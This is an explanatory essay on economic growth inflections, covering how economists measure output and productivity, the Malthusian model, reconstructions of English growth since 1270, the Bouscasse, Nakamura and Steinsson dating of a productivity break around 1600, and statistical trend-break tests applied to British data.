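# Turning points in economic growth: how they are dated and whether they can be anticipated

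## What a change in the growth rate is

Economic growth is the rise over time in what an economy produces. For most of recorded history it was so slow that people could live their whole lives without seeing any. Where it did speed up, it usually slowed down again, so lasting changes in the growth rate have been rare. The most famous took place in Britain, and scholars' dates for it differ by about two hundred years, from the seventeenth century to the nineteenth. Interest in the subject has revived because some economists expect automation to bring another such change, which raises the question of whether anyone would anticipate it, or notice it once it had begun.

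A growth inflection is a lasting change in the rate at which output grows, rather than a one-time change in its level. Whether researchers find one depends first on which output they measure.

### GDP, GDP per person and productivity

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines GDP as the value of the goods and services that businesses and government produce, minus the value of those used up in production. Without the subtraction, flour would be counted twice, once when the mill sells it and again as part of the value of the bread. Statisticians use prices to add up different goods and services, such as bread and haircuts, and adjust for inflation to compare one year with another. GDP per person is GDP divided by population.

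Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to the combined inputs of labour, capital and land. Its growth is the part of output growth that more inputs do not explain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, this includes the effects of technology, efficiency, returns to scale, and the movement of resources from one use to another. The Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that the output of American businesses outside farming rose by 2.6% in 2025. Capital input rose by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%, for a combined rise of 1.7%. That left TFP growth of 0.8%, after rounding. Because TFP growth is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any errors in measuring output or inputs.

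The three measures need not change pace together, and a little algebra shows why. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from a simple production function for pre-industrial England:

Y = A × Z^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, A is TFP, Z is land, L is labour, and α measures how much land matters. If the amount of land never changes and labour moves with population, then to a close approximation

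- growth of GDP = TFP growth + (1 − α) × population growth
- growth of GDP per person = TFP growth − α × population growth

As an illustration, suppose α is one half and TFP grows by 0.2% a year. If population grows by 0.4% a year, GDP also grows by 0.4% and GDP per person does not grow. If population growth then stops, GDP growth falls to 0.2% and growth in GDP per person rises to 0.2%, while TFP growth is unchanged. Whether there is a turning point, and in which direction, therefore depends on the series used.

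Using reconstructed Dutch accounts, Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, finds that Holland's GDP per person rose by roughly 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s and then stopped rising. GDP itself kept growing until the 1640s, but population grew at least as fast. In the eighteenth century, GDP per person rose by 0.08% a year even though GDP shrank by 0.03% a year, because population shrank faster, by 0.11% a year.

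### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential, so output takes the same number of years to double however large the economy becomes. This doubling time is exactly ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g), where g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction. Dividing 70 by the percentage rate is close enough for most purposes.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Growth over a century |
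|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,310 | 3% |
| 0.3% | about 231 | 35% |
| 1% | about 70 | 170% (2.7 times the start) |
| 2% | about 35 | 624% (7.2 times the start) |

When annual growth rises from 0.03% to 0.3%, the rate is ten times higher, but after thirty years output is only 9% larger, a gain that one bad harvest could hide. A rise from 1% to 2% only doubles the rate, but over a lifetime it means that income quadruples instead of doubling.

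### Three kinds of speeding up

Suppose an economy has been growing at 1% a year. If an invention raises growth to 2% for the five years it takes to spread, and growth then returns to 1%, the change is a shift in the level of output. If growth rises to 2% permanently, the change is a shift in the growth rate. The growth rate could also keep rising by 0.3 percentage points every year, to 1.3% in the first year, 1.6% in the second, and so on.

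| Year | No change | Shift in level | Shift in rate | Steadily rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 103.0 | 106.1 | 106.1 | 104.9 |
| 5 | 105.1 | 110.4 | 110.4 | 109.9 |
| 10 | 110.5 | 116.0 | 121.9 | 129.8 |
| 20 | 122.0 | 128.2 | 148.6 | 224.9 |

After five years the three accelerating economies are within half a per cent of one another. Two have identical output, so no statistical method could tell them apart from output alone. After twenty years the difference is easy to see. The economy with the one-off invention is about 5% above its old path and will stay there, while the others keep pulling away.

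People still disagree about which of the last two columns better describes human history. *A note on historical economic growth*, a Cold Takes post, contrasts two accounts. In one, history is a series of distinct "growth modes" (foraging, farming, industry), each with its own pace. In the other, growth accelerates continuously because more ideas produce more output, more output supports more people, and more people have more ideas. Such feedback can produce hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage rate rises with output and doubling times shrink. The post leans towards continuous acceleration but calls the fit with past data ambiguous.

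### The Malthusian economy

Before industrialisation most accelerations turned out to be shifts in level, and the usual explanation goes back to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who published his essay on population in 1798. A Malthusian economy is one in which land is fixed and population responds to income, so that extra people push wages back down. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* builds the model from three assumptions:

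1. Birth rates rise with living standards.
2. Death rates fall as living standards rise.
3. Living standards fall as population grows.

The third assumption rests on diminishing returns. A farmer alone on fifty acres will keep cattle and leave them mostly to themselves. More workers make it possible to milk cows, then to plough for grain, then to weed a garden by hoe. Each step produces more from the land, but each additional worker adds less than the one before.

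Together, these assumptions imply that income per head settles at a stable level. Above that level, births exceed deaths, so population grows and income per head falls. Below it, the reverse happens. Economists call this level subsistence income, a slightly misleading name, since it depends on a society's birth and death rates and can be far above starvation. The daily wage of an unskilled English farm labourer bought about eighteen pounds of wheat in 1400 and about nine in 1650. Population was stable at both dates, so both wages count as subsistence, even though two pounds would have kept the labourer alive and fit for work.

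CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick*, a chapter of an economics textbook, describes what happens when such an economy gets a better plough. At the start, 1,500 farmers each produce 500 kg of grain, which is the subsistence level. The plough raises each farmer's output to 600 kg. Better-fed families have more surviving children, so the land per farmer shrinks and output per farmer falls back to 500 kg, now with 2,100 farmers. Total output has risen 40%, from 750 tonnes to 1,050, but output per person is unchanged.

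The population record fits the Malthusian model. *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* puts world population at 0.1 million in 130,000 BC and 770 million in 1800, which implies an average of only 2.005 surviving children per woman. English wages also fit the model, at least until the seventeenth century. In CORE Econ's figures, plague cut the population from 4.9 million in the 1280s to 2.3 million in the 1490s, while the wage index rose from 61 to 96. By the 1610s, the population had recovered to 4.7 million and the index had fallen to 57.

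If inventions keep coming, the equation for GDP per person implies that income per person stops rising once population growth equals TFP growth divided by α. With α at one half, TFP growth of 0.1% a year supports population growth of 0.2% and GDP growth of 0.2%. If TFP growth doubles permanently to 0.2%, GDP growth doubles permanently to 0.4%. Income per person rises until population grows fast enough to offset the faster TFP growth, then stays at that higher level. The change is therefore a growth inflection in TFP and GDP but only a shift in level for GDP per person. Lasting growth in income per person requires productivity growth too fast for even the highest possible population growth to offset, production that depends less on land, or parents who no longer have larger families when they grow richer.

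### Efflorescences

In a 2002 article in the Journal of World History, the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone introduced the word "efflorescence" for bursts of prosperity in pre-industrial societies. His cases include medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China. An efflorescence looks very much like modern growth while it lasts. A cluster of innovations raises output faster than population grows, so both population and living standards rise for some decades.

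The growth ends because the innovations behind it stop raising productivity. Goldstone notes that services in Holland rose from 48.4% of output in the 1540s to 64.7% by the 1560s as better ships, trade, and wind and peat power took hold, and that the structure of the economy then hardly changed for two centuries. A country can reorganise around cheap shipping only once. Without a new source of productivity, population growth absorbs whatever gains remain.

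Historians disagree about whether income falls back afterwards. Goldstone thinks that societies usually kept most of what they had gained, a "ratchet effect". Broadberry (2020), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, replies that if this had been the norm, income would have trended upwards for most of world history, whereas it stagnated. He distinguishes two patterns. In Italy, income rose after the Black Death and fell again when population recovered. In Britain and Holland, it rose and then stayed on a plateau until the next rise. The distinction seems worth keeping, because occasional gains that are never lost are themselves a kind of growth. A lasting gain of 20% once a century, for example, averages 0.18% a year. But during a plateau, nobody could tell from income alone that another rise was coming.

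The fading of an efflorescence would also not be obvious to people living through it. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that in England a doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. At that rate, a population reduced by plague before the Industrial Revolution needed more than a century to recover half its loss. They also estimate that a few centuries of modest productivity growth could keep wages at several times their level in other periods, and that wages would then take centuries more to fall. VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, however, reports econometric evidence of faster convergence, strong enough to account for stagnation from the dark ages to the industrial revolution. If the slower estimates are right, incomes can rise for several generations in a Malthusian economy, so such a rise is weak evidence that an economy has stopped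 being Malthusian.

### Forecasting, recognising and dating

Anticipating a change in the growth rate, recognising it as it happens and dating it afterwards are separate problems, and success means something different for each.

Forecasting a change in the growth rate means saying beforehand in which direction the rate will change, by roughly how much and by when. A general hope that machines will make people richer is not such a forecast, even if they do make people richer. A forecast also has to do better than the assumption that growth will continue as before, which is right in nearly every year, and it has to come from a method that does not predict a new era every decade.

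Recognition means telling, from the figures available at the time, that growth has changed and that the change will last. Success would mean a correct call within perhaps a decade or two, with few false alarms. Noise makes recognition slow. Suppose that growth in single years varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and that each year is independent of the last. The average over n years then has a standard error of 2/√n. A common threshold for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors. A rise of one percentage point reaches that threshold only after 16 years, and a rise of 0.3 points takes about 178 years. This calculation also assumes that the figures are accurate, which is optimistic because they can be revised. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of American growth in output per hour over the current business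 cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mostly because it had revised hours worked. Goldstone imagines an observer in 1750 who looks back over fifty years of British income growth and finds it no different from the average since the thirteenth century.

Dating a change afterwards is the easiest of the three because the later data are available. It succeeds when researchers using different sources and methods arrive at about the same date for the same measure, with an honest margin of error. The margin is wide for distant centuries. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts*, a reply to Goldstone, discusses a Dutch estimate that GDP per person fell by 15.6% in 1546, and concludes only that 1546 was a rather bad year and 1547 a much better one. Even a firm date tells us little about whether anyone could have forecast the change.

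### Some dates to hold on to

Income per person in England barely grew before the seventeenth century. Goldstone cites one statistical analysis in which it grew by 0.03% a year up to 1663. After an uneven period that scholars still debate, it was growing at about 1% a year in the nineteenth century. In the United States it has grown at about 2% a year for some 150 years. Over a seventy-year life, growth of 0.03% a year raises a person's income by 2%, growth of 1% doubles it, and growth of 2% quadruples it.

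## When England began to grow, from reconstructed output and wages

No English government compiled national accounts when growth began, so economic historians reconstruct them from manor accounts, export records, tax returns and parish registers. Some add up what the country produced, while others add up what people earned from producing it, which in principle gives the same total. A more recent method infers productivity from wages and population without estimating the total. Each method has weaknesses, and the estimated date and size of England's acceleration depend partly on which one a historian trusts.

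### Adding up output

Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole set the modern pattern for reconstructing output in 1962. For each part of the economy they found an indicator of output, weighted it by that part's share of the total, and combined the results for a series of benchmark years. Their estimates supported the traditional view of a sharp take-off during the Industrial Revolution.

In the 1980s Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley revised that picture downwards, partly because of a mistake in how earlier work had weighted industries. Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, trace the mistake to Walther Hoffmann's 1955 index of industrial production. Hoffmann had figures for only 56% of industrial output. He scaled up all his weights in proportion to cover the rest, as though the missing industries had grown like the ones he could measure. But his sample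 included cotton and iron, which grew much faster than other industries, and the scaling nearly doubled their weight.

If cotton and iron made up a tenth of industry and grew by 5% a year while everything else grew by 1%, industry as a whole would grow by 1.4%. Hoffmann's scaling would give them a weight of 18% and raise the estimated growth rate to 1.7%. Crafts and Harley scaled up only the other industries. Crafts also lowered the estimates for commerce, where Deane and Cole's method of adjusting for prices had produced implausibly fast growth in the early nineteenth century.

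Slower growth during the Industrial Revolution implies that the country was richer before it. If income per person was 100 in 1830 and had grown by 1% a year since 1760, it was about 50 in 1760. With growth of 0.5% a year, it was about 71. The revision therefore implied that part of the growth had happened in earlier centuries, for which nobody yet had a comparable series.

Broadberry and colleagues built a series of output per person that starts in 1270, and published a book on it in 2015. For grain, they estimate the area under each crop, multiply it by the yield per acre, and subtract what farmers kept for seed or fed to working animals. For livestock, they multiply the number of animals by the share that gave milk, meat or wool and by the yield of each animal. For industry, they use the surviving evidence on tin, iron and coal output, the wool that England did not export, hides, and the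 number of new book titles. For services, they use government revenue, shipping, the growth of markets and towns, and similar indicators. They then weight the sectors by their shares of output in benchmark years and divide the total by population.

They find that income per head grew by 0.20% a year in England between 1270 and 1700, and by 0.48% a year in Great Britain between 1700 and 1870. Income per head more than doubled in each period, but the growth came in bursts. It rose during the Black Death crisis of the fourteenth century, stayed roughly level from about 1450 to 1650, and rose again in the second half of the seventeenth century. Later bursts came in 1780–1801 and 1830–1870.

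The series has a figure for every year, which makes it look more precise than it is. For some activities, the yearly figures are interpolated between distant benchmarks. For housing and domestic service before 1700, the team assumed that output grew in line with population, so the series cannot show any change in output per head. Manor accounts end in 1492, and probate inventories, which list a dead farmer's possessions, begin only in 1553. For the years between, the team estimated farm output from how much food people would have bought given prices and wages, so the farm series is not an independent check on the wage evidence for those sixty years. The long-run average still has some value, but the series cannot be used to find the exact year in which growth changed.

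### Adding up incomes

The wage evidence has long suggested something much bleaker. The economic historian Gregory Clark used incomes to rebuild the accounts from 1209 onward. He reasoned that if the same land, labour and capital produce more, their owners must together earn more. Productivity growth is therefore a weighted average of the growth in real rents, real wages and the return on capital. Economists call this the dual approach.

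In Clark's estimates, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. This is hard to reconcile with other evidence, such as Robert Allen's estimate that productivity in farming alone was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy, unless they were measurement error.

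There are good reasons to suspect measurement error in Clark's estimates. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that he had little data on the quantities of land, labour and capital, so he had to guess how much weight each deserved. To estimate the wage bill, he assumed that 34% of the population worked 300 days a year throughout more than six centuries. His 2010 series for land rents fell by 32% between 1250 and 1500, while his 2016 version rose by 45% over the same years. Clark also later corrected a calculation error in the 2010 productivity series that had lowered productivity by about 22% between 1540 and 1550.

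Daily wages also differ from yearly incomes, which depend on the number of days worked. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate that this number fell sharply after the Black Death, recovered by the early seventeenth century, and then rose far above its old level. Other historians find much smaller changes. If Humphries and Weisdorf are right, output per person could grow after 1600 even while a day's labour bought no more than before, which would explain part of the gap between the two kinds of series.

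### Productivity as a shift in the demand for labour

Bouscasse and colleagues, whose article appeared in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, avoid most of the missing data by relying mainly on real wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for the period. They start from the Malthusian production function in which land is fixed. If employers compete for workers, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. In logarithms this gives the labour demand curve

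w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, a is productivity, l is the amount of labour and φ is a constant. The slope α tells how far wages fall when the number of workers rises. Along a given curve, more people means lower wages. If wages and population rise together, the curve itself must have shifted, and the size of the shift is the growth in productivity.

A plot of English wages against population can show when productivity began to grow. Wages rose when the plagues reduced the population and fell as it recovered, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. That could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. During the seventeenth century the points begin to move up and to the right, away from the old curve.

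Measuring the shift requires a value for α. An ordinary regression of wages on population would give a misleading one, because higher productivity raises wages and so, in a Malthusian economy, also raises population. The Black Death of 1348 avoids this problem because it changed population for reasons unrelated to productivity. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s gives α = 0.70. The comparison skips the 1350s because a statute of 1351 tried to hold wages at their level before the plague. With α at 0.70, the paper's estimate of a 32% population loss from the Black Death implies a wage rise of about 31%.

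This assumes that the plague far outweighed everything else that affected wages over those twenty years. A check that estimated the slope from the whole period, using a full model of how population responds to income, gave very similar results.

The slope can be applied to a decade in which population grows by 10.4%, the average per decade for England between 1740 and 1860, and the real wage rises by an illustrative 2%.

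- Change in w: ln 1.02 = 0.020
- Change in l: ln 1.104 = 0.099
- Change in a: 0.020 + 0.70 × 0.099 = 0.089

Productivity has risen by about 9.3%, but wages have risen by only 2% because population growth offset the rest of the gain. In the fourteenth century, wages alone would overstate productivity growth, because they rose a great deal but nearly all of the rise came from the fall in population.

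The authors repeat this for every decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. They separate lasting changes in productivity from passing ones, such as those due to weather, and allow the average growth rate to change twice. They fix the later change at 1810 in advance, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimate only the earlier one from the data. Its most likely date is 1600. Since every figure is a ten-year average, and the 1610s and 1620s are also plausible, "1600" is shorthand for the early seventeenth century.

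The preferred estimates of productivity growth are zero before 1600, 2% a decade (about 0.2% a year) from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade (about 0.5% a year) from 1810 to 1860. "Zero" here means too small to detect, and growth of 0.4% a decade would also fit the medieval data.

The date has some support from Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi, who found that the share of English workers in farming was stable through the sixteenth century and began a long fall around 1600. The output series fits the date less well. By 1600 population had largely recovered from the Black Death and building workers' wages had returned to where they started, but Broadberry and colleagues' plateau lies above the level of income before the plague. Part of the difference may be that GDP includes rents and profits, while a labourer's wage does not. Both reconstructions show a change by the later seventeenth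 century.

### The falling importance of land

Whether the model shows growth then speeding up sharply around 1810 depends heavily on how it treats land. Bouscasse and colleagues report three versions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Productivity growth per decade | Land and labour only | With capital added | With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 0% (−1 to 2) | 0% (−1 to 1) | 0% (−1 to 1) |
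| 1600 to about 1800 | 4% (2 to 9) | 3% (1 to 5) | 2% (1 to 4) |
| From 1810 | 19% (17 to 22) | 16% (11 to 20) | 5% (3 to 8) |

All three versions use the same wage and population data. For the period after 1810, the interval in the last column does not overlap with either of the others. Each interval covers the uncertainty within one model, and here the choice of model matters far more.

The case for the last column begins with energy. A pre-industrial economy got its energy from food for people, feed for animals and firewood, all of which need land. E. A. Wrigley's figures for England and Wales show how completely coal changed this dependence on land.

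| | 1560 | 1700 | 1750 | 1800 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy used (petajoules) | 65 | 169 | 231 | 517 | 1,835 |
| Of which coal | 7 | 84 | 141 | 409 | 1,689 |
| Coal's share | 11% | 50% | 61% | 79% | 92% |

Rents support the same conclusion. After 1760 labour and capital grew very rapidly while the supply of land stayed fixed. If production had still depended on land as much as before, competition for land should have driven rents up steeply, but they rose only modestly. The authors therefore infer that land's exponent in the production function, the percentage by which output rises when land increases by 1%, fell from 0.54 before the Industrial Revolution to 0.29 by 1860. The exponent on capital rose from 0.23 to 0.35 and the exponent on labour from 0.23 to 0.36.

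The decade worked through above shows why this matters. Once capital enters the model, and as long as the return on capital stays the same, the change in productivity is

Δa = (1 − β) × Δw + α × Δl

where α is now land's exponent and β is capital's. With the pre-industrial exponents, the same decade gives productivity growth of 7.1% instead of 9.3%, because some of the rise in the demand for labour came from people having more capital to work with. With the exponents for 1860, it gives only 4.2%. When land matters less, an extra 10% of people depresses wages less, so it takes less productivity growth to explain why wages did not fall. A model that keeps land's importance at its medieval level has to assume enormous productivity growth after 1810 to offset a squeeze on land that was in fact easing.

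Changing exponents also make productivity harder to define, since production methods differ from one decade to the next. The paper therefore uses a Malmquist index, which is the geometric average of two ratios. Each ratio divides what the later decade's methods would produce by what the earlier decade's methods would produce from the same inputs. The first ratio uses the earlier decade's inputs, and the second uses the later decade's.

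Technology may have mattered more in the Industrial Revolution than the 5% suggests. The steam engine was a new technology, but this model counts its effect on the need for land as structural change instead of productivity. The paper acknowledges that this label depends on how detailed a model one chooses, though the choice doesn't change how fast output grew.

Their timing of the fall in land's importance also seems partly due to the data. The model holds the exponents constant until the 1760s because the figures for capital begin only then. But coal already provided half the country's energy in 1700. If land had begun to matter less by then, some of the growth of 2% a decade before 1800 may also be structural change.

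### How the estimates changed between drafts

The same sensitivity shows up in the history of the paper, which went through several versions before publication.

| Version | Growth per decade from 1600 | Growth per decade after the later break | Productivity in 1850 compared with 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouscasse and colleagues, June 2021 | 4% | 18%, from 1810 | about 440% higher |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, slides of November 2022 | 3% | 4%, from 1760 | not given |
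| Bouscasse and colleagues, March 2023 | 3% | 6%, from 1770 | about 130% higher |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, September 2024 | 2% | 5%, from 1810 | 96% higher |
| Bouscasse and colleagues, journal article of 2025 | 2% | 5%, from 1810 | 95% higher |

The finding that growth began in 1600, with none before, held in every revision. The later acceleration was much less robust. The estimated increase in productivity growth was 14 percentage points a decade in the 2021 version and one in the slides of late 2022. The main change between those versions was allowing land to become less important.

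In the 2021 draft, Bouscasse and colleagues wrote that their results supported a revolutionary Industrial Revolution, closer to Deane and Cole's view than to Crafts and Harley's. The revised increase from 2% to 5% is much harder to describe that way. The revisions seem to me improvements, since an economy powered by coal depended less on land, but they mean that the date of 1600 deserves more confidence than any single figure for the acceleration after 1800.

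### Engels' pause

Real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, though they should have risen if productivity was growing throughout the eighteenth century. In the wage series of Charles Feinstein and Robert Allen, the stagnation lasts a few decades longer. Economists call this stagnation Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of the English working class in 1845.

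Engels thought wages stayed flat because the gains of industry went overwhelmingly to capitalists. Economists have recently taken up the same idea in discussing automation. Bouscasse and colleagues offer a Malthusian explanation instead, in which rapid population growth held wages down. In the simplest version of their model, where productivity grows by 4% a decade and α is 0.70, population growth of about 6% a decade is enough to keep wages flat. The English population grew by an average of 10.4% a decade between 1740 and 1860, from 6 million to almost 20 million.

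Allen agrees that wages would not have stagnated without population growth, but he adds that capital accumulated slowly and that employers could not easily substitute it for labour. In his model, the stagnation ends when capital catches up with population. Bouscasse and colleagues give more weight to the falling importance of land.

The method cannot settle the argument with Engels because it assumes that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output. A constant gap between wages and that amount would not distort the estimates. But if the gap widened during industrialisation, as Engels' account might suggest, productivity grew faster than the method shows and population explains less of the pause. The exponents partly support Engels, since capital's share of income rises in the model, but labour's share also rises and landowners' share falls.

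The pause may also have been less severe than daily wages suggest. If people were working more days, their yearly incomes rose even though their daily pay did not. With Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates of days worked included, higher incomes can account for most of the population boom after 1740. This helps explain how a country with stagnant daily wages could feed so many more people.

### What a start in 1600 implies about causes

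In a well-known 1989 article, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for English growth. In their account, the settlement that followed made property secure by dividing power between Parliament, the Crown and the courts. If productivity began to grow around 1600, the Revolution cannot have started that growth. In the simplest version of their model, Bouscasse and colleagues find that productivity had already risen by 34% between 1600 and 1680. Its growth rate barely changed afterwards, from 4.2% a decade between 1640 and 1680 to 4.5% between 1680 and 1810. The evidence is not conclusive, since the same model leaves roughly a one-in-four chance that the break came in 1680 or later.

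The date helps less in choosing among the remaining explanations, because so much was happening in England around 1600 that all of them fit reasonably well. Henry VIII had seized the monasteries' land and put much of it on the market. Printing had made books cheap, and literacy was spreading. Skilled Protestants were arriving from the continent. Overseas trade was expanding, and London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. Allen has stressed a slower process in which small farmers gained secure rights to their land over several centuries, which gave them a reason to improve it.

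The productivity series cannot separate these causes, because productivity is a residual that in this model includes institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation as well as technology. A reform that put the same fields to better use would raise it just as a better plough would. Some of the causes may also have led to others. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argue that Atlantic trade enriched merchants, who then used the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution to obtain secure property rights. On that account, growth came before the political change and helped cause it. The institutions could still have helped sustain growth, for example through the many acts by which Parliament reorganised landholding after 1688.

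## Statistical tests for a break in the British trend

Historians long judged by eye which bends in a reconstructed annual series were lasting changes in growth and which were runs of good or bad harvests. Statistical tests replace this judgment with a rule for finding trend breaks, which are dates when the estimated long-run growth rate of a series changes. The tests have settled less than one might hope, because their results depend on how many breaks are allowed and on what is assumed to happen after an ordinary bad year.

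### Fitting lines to the logarithm of output

On a logarithmic scale, growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A simple break test fits the equation

ln y = a + b × t + c × (years since T) + u

where y is output, t is the year, T is the possible break and u is the deviation from trend. "Years since T" is zero before the break. Growth is therefore b before T and b + c afterwards, and if c is zero a single line will do.

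The line with a kink never fits worse than the straight one, because setting c, the change in slope, to zero gives the straight line. The test therefore compares the improvement in fit with what noise alone would usually produce. If researchers have no reason to fix the break year T in advance, a computer can try every year and keep the one that fits best. But the best of several hundred tries will often improve the fit considerably even in a series with no break, so the test needs a higher threshold. A widely used method by Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron adds breaks until one more would not improve the fit enough.

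A trend made of several such lines is called a segmented trend. A smoothing filter has no break dates. The best known, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, fits a curve that stays close to the data, subject to a penalty for bending whose size the researcher chooses. The growth rate along the curve can change slightly every year.

### Whether shocks fade

Suppose a bad harvest cuts output by 10%. Output may climb back to the old trend line within a few years, or it may resume normal growth from the lower point and never make up the loss. Statisticians call a series of the first kind trend-stationary and one of the second kind difference-stationary, or say that it has a unit root. The name comes from the equation

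u(this year) = ρ × u(last year) + new shock

When ρ equals one, all of last year's deviation carries over. The usual test, by David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, assumes that ρ is one and rejects that assumption if deviations shrink fast enough.

This matters for dating because a series with permanent shocks can drift away from its old trend line for decades without any change in its underlying growth rate. Conversely, if growth did change and a researcher fits one line through both halves, output stays on one side of the line for decades and the shocks look permanent. *The Great Wars, The Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, a study of 16 countries with up to 130 years of data each, finds that allowing for one break makes it easier to reject the hypothesis that shocks are permanent. Testing for breaks therefore requires knowing how shocks behave, which a researcher can't test properly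 without already knowing the breaks.

### Four growth rates for Britain

Nicholas Crafts had helped to revise estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution downwards. He and the statistician Terence Mills later tested Broadberry and colleagues' new output figures in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (2017). They took the figures as reliable, extended them from 1870 to 1913, and fitted segmented trends to four measures of output. Any errors in those figures carry over into all their estimates.

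| Measure | Period | Trend growth a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| | 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| | 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| | 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97 to 1.09 |
| Industrial output per person | before 1663 | 0.15% | 0.09 to 0.21 |
| | 1663–1822 | 0.63% | 0.51 to 0.75 |
| | 1822–1913 | 1.62% | 1.44 to 1.80 |
| GDP | 1476–1781 | 0.60% | 0.56 to 0.64 |
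| | 1781–1913 | 2.04% | 2.00 to 2.08 |
| Industrial output | 1446–1781 | 0.67% | 0.65 to 0.69 |
| | 1781–1913 | 2.66% | 2.61 to 2.71 |

In the first series, the Black Death raised the level of GDP per person by 36% but left its growth rate unchanged at 0.03% a year. The first lasting rise in the growth rate came in the 1660s, a century before the Industrial Revolution. About two thirds of that increase was then lost for over a hundred years.

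The later acceleration came in 1781 for total output but in 1822 for output per person. Population growth explains the gap, since most of the extra output in those four decades went to supporting more people. The date when the Industrial Revolution changed British growth therefore depends on which measure is used, even within one set of accounts.

For total industrial output and total GDP, a curved trend after 1781 fits better than a straight one. Growth in industrial output rises to a peak of 2.99% a year in 1842 and then declines, while GDP growth peaks at 2.27% in 1857. With this curved trend, the Industrial Revolution appears as a long rise and fall in the growth rate. Crafts and Mills found no such curve in the two per-person series.

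The intervals in the table are narrow partly because of how Crafts and Mills chose the dates. They picked the breaks by eye, starting from Broadberry and colleagues' account of when growth changed, and then checked that nearby years fitted no better. They judged automatic methods for finding breaks still too immature for series in which one year's deviation carries over into the next. The intervals therefore include uncertainty about the slopes, given the chosen dates, but not uncertainty about the dates themselves. Crafts and Mills's agreement with Broadberry and colleagues is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because they used the same data and started from the same dates.

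The same authors show how much the method matters by applying a Hodrick-Prescott filter to the same data, with a penalty a hundred times the usual one for annual figures. The standard error of trend growth is then about 0.8 percentage points through most of the period, which is larger than the whole rise of 0.76 points after 1822. With this filter, no difference in trend growth between any two periods is significant at conventional levels, and even Victorian growth is not clearly above zero.

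The results differ so much because the segmented model assumes that growth was constant from 1822 to 1913 and uses all 91 years to measure it. The filter allows growth to drift, so each estimate rests mainly on the surrounding decades. Crafts and Mills prefer the segmented model, partly because unit-root tests indicate that GDP per person returned to its trend line after shocks in every segment. When they ran the same test on the whole period after 1663 as one segment, the result suggested that shocks were permanent.

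They also reject what the filter seems to imply, that even in the nineteenth century a forecaster could not have ruled out a reversal of growth. Their view is reasonable as history, but a forecaster in 1850 could not have known that the current segment would last another sixty years.

### What marks an industrial revolution

Crafts and Mills had argued for two decades with David Greasley and Les Oxley about what would count as a break in British industrial output. In 1994 Greasley and Oxley proposed that the Industrial Revolution was a distinct epoch because shocks to output had permanent effects during it and temporary effects before and after. On this view, a new technique in 1800 raised the path of output permanently, whereas output soon recovered from a disturbance in 1750. Their reply to Crafts and Mills, *Endogenous Growth, Trend Output, and the Industrial Revolution* (1997), kept the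 dates of 1780 to 1851 for this epoch.

Greasley and Oxley (2010), in *Cliometrics and Time Series Econometrics*, describe evidence that includes unit-root tests and a measure of persistence. The measure is close to zero when shocks fade and equals one when the series is a random walk. Researchers must choose how many years ahead to look when calculating it.

| Industrial output | Unit-root test | Persistence, 30 years | Persistence, 5 years |
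|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1780 | shocks fade | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 1780–1851 | permanent shocks not rejected | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 1851–1913 | shocks fade | 0.65 | 0.83 |

The Industrial Revolution stands out over a thirty-year window but not over a five-year one. Greasley and Oxley consider the shorter window misleading, which is fair because lasting effects take time to appear. But the thirty-year estimates have large standard errors, 0.40 for 1780–1851 and 0.27 for 1851–1913, so the difference between those two periods could easily be due to chance.

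Crafts and Mills objected that an industrial revolution should mean a large rise in the trend growth of output, whatever happens to shocks. They also thought Greasley and Oxley should have tested permanent shocks against a curved trend rather than a straight one, because growth was speeding up. The new data gave much the same result. The test cannot reject permanent shocks to industrial output between 1782 and 1851 with a straight trend, but it firmly rejects them over 1782–1913 with a curved one.

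Seventy years of data are too few to distinguish a trend that changes slope from one that moves randomly, and failing to reject the hypothesis that shocks were permanent is weak evidence that they were. Crafts and Mills's criterion is more useful for dating the change in growth, because an economy could meet Greasley and Oxley's even if its average growth never rose.

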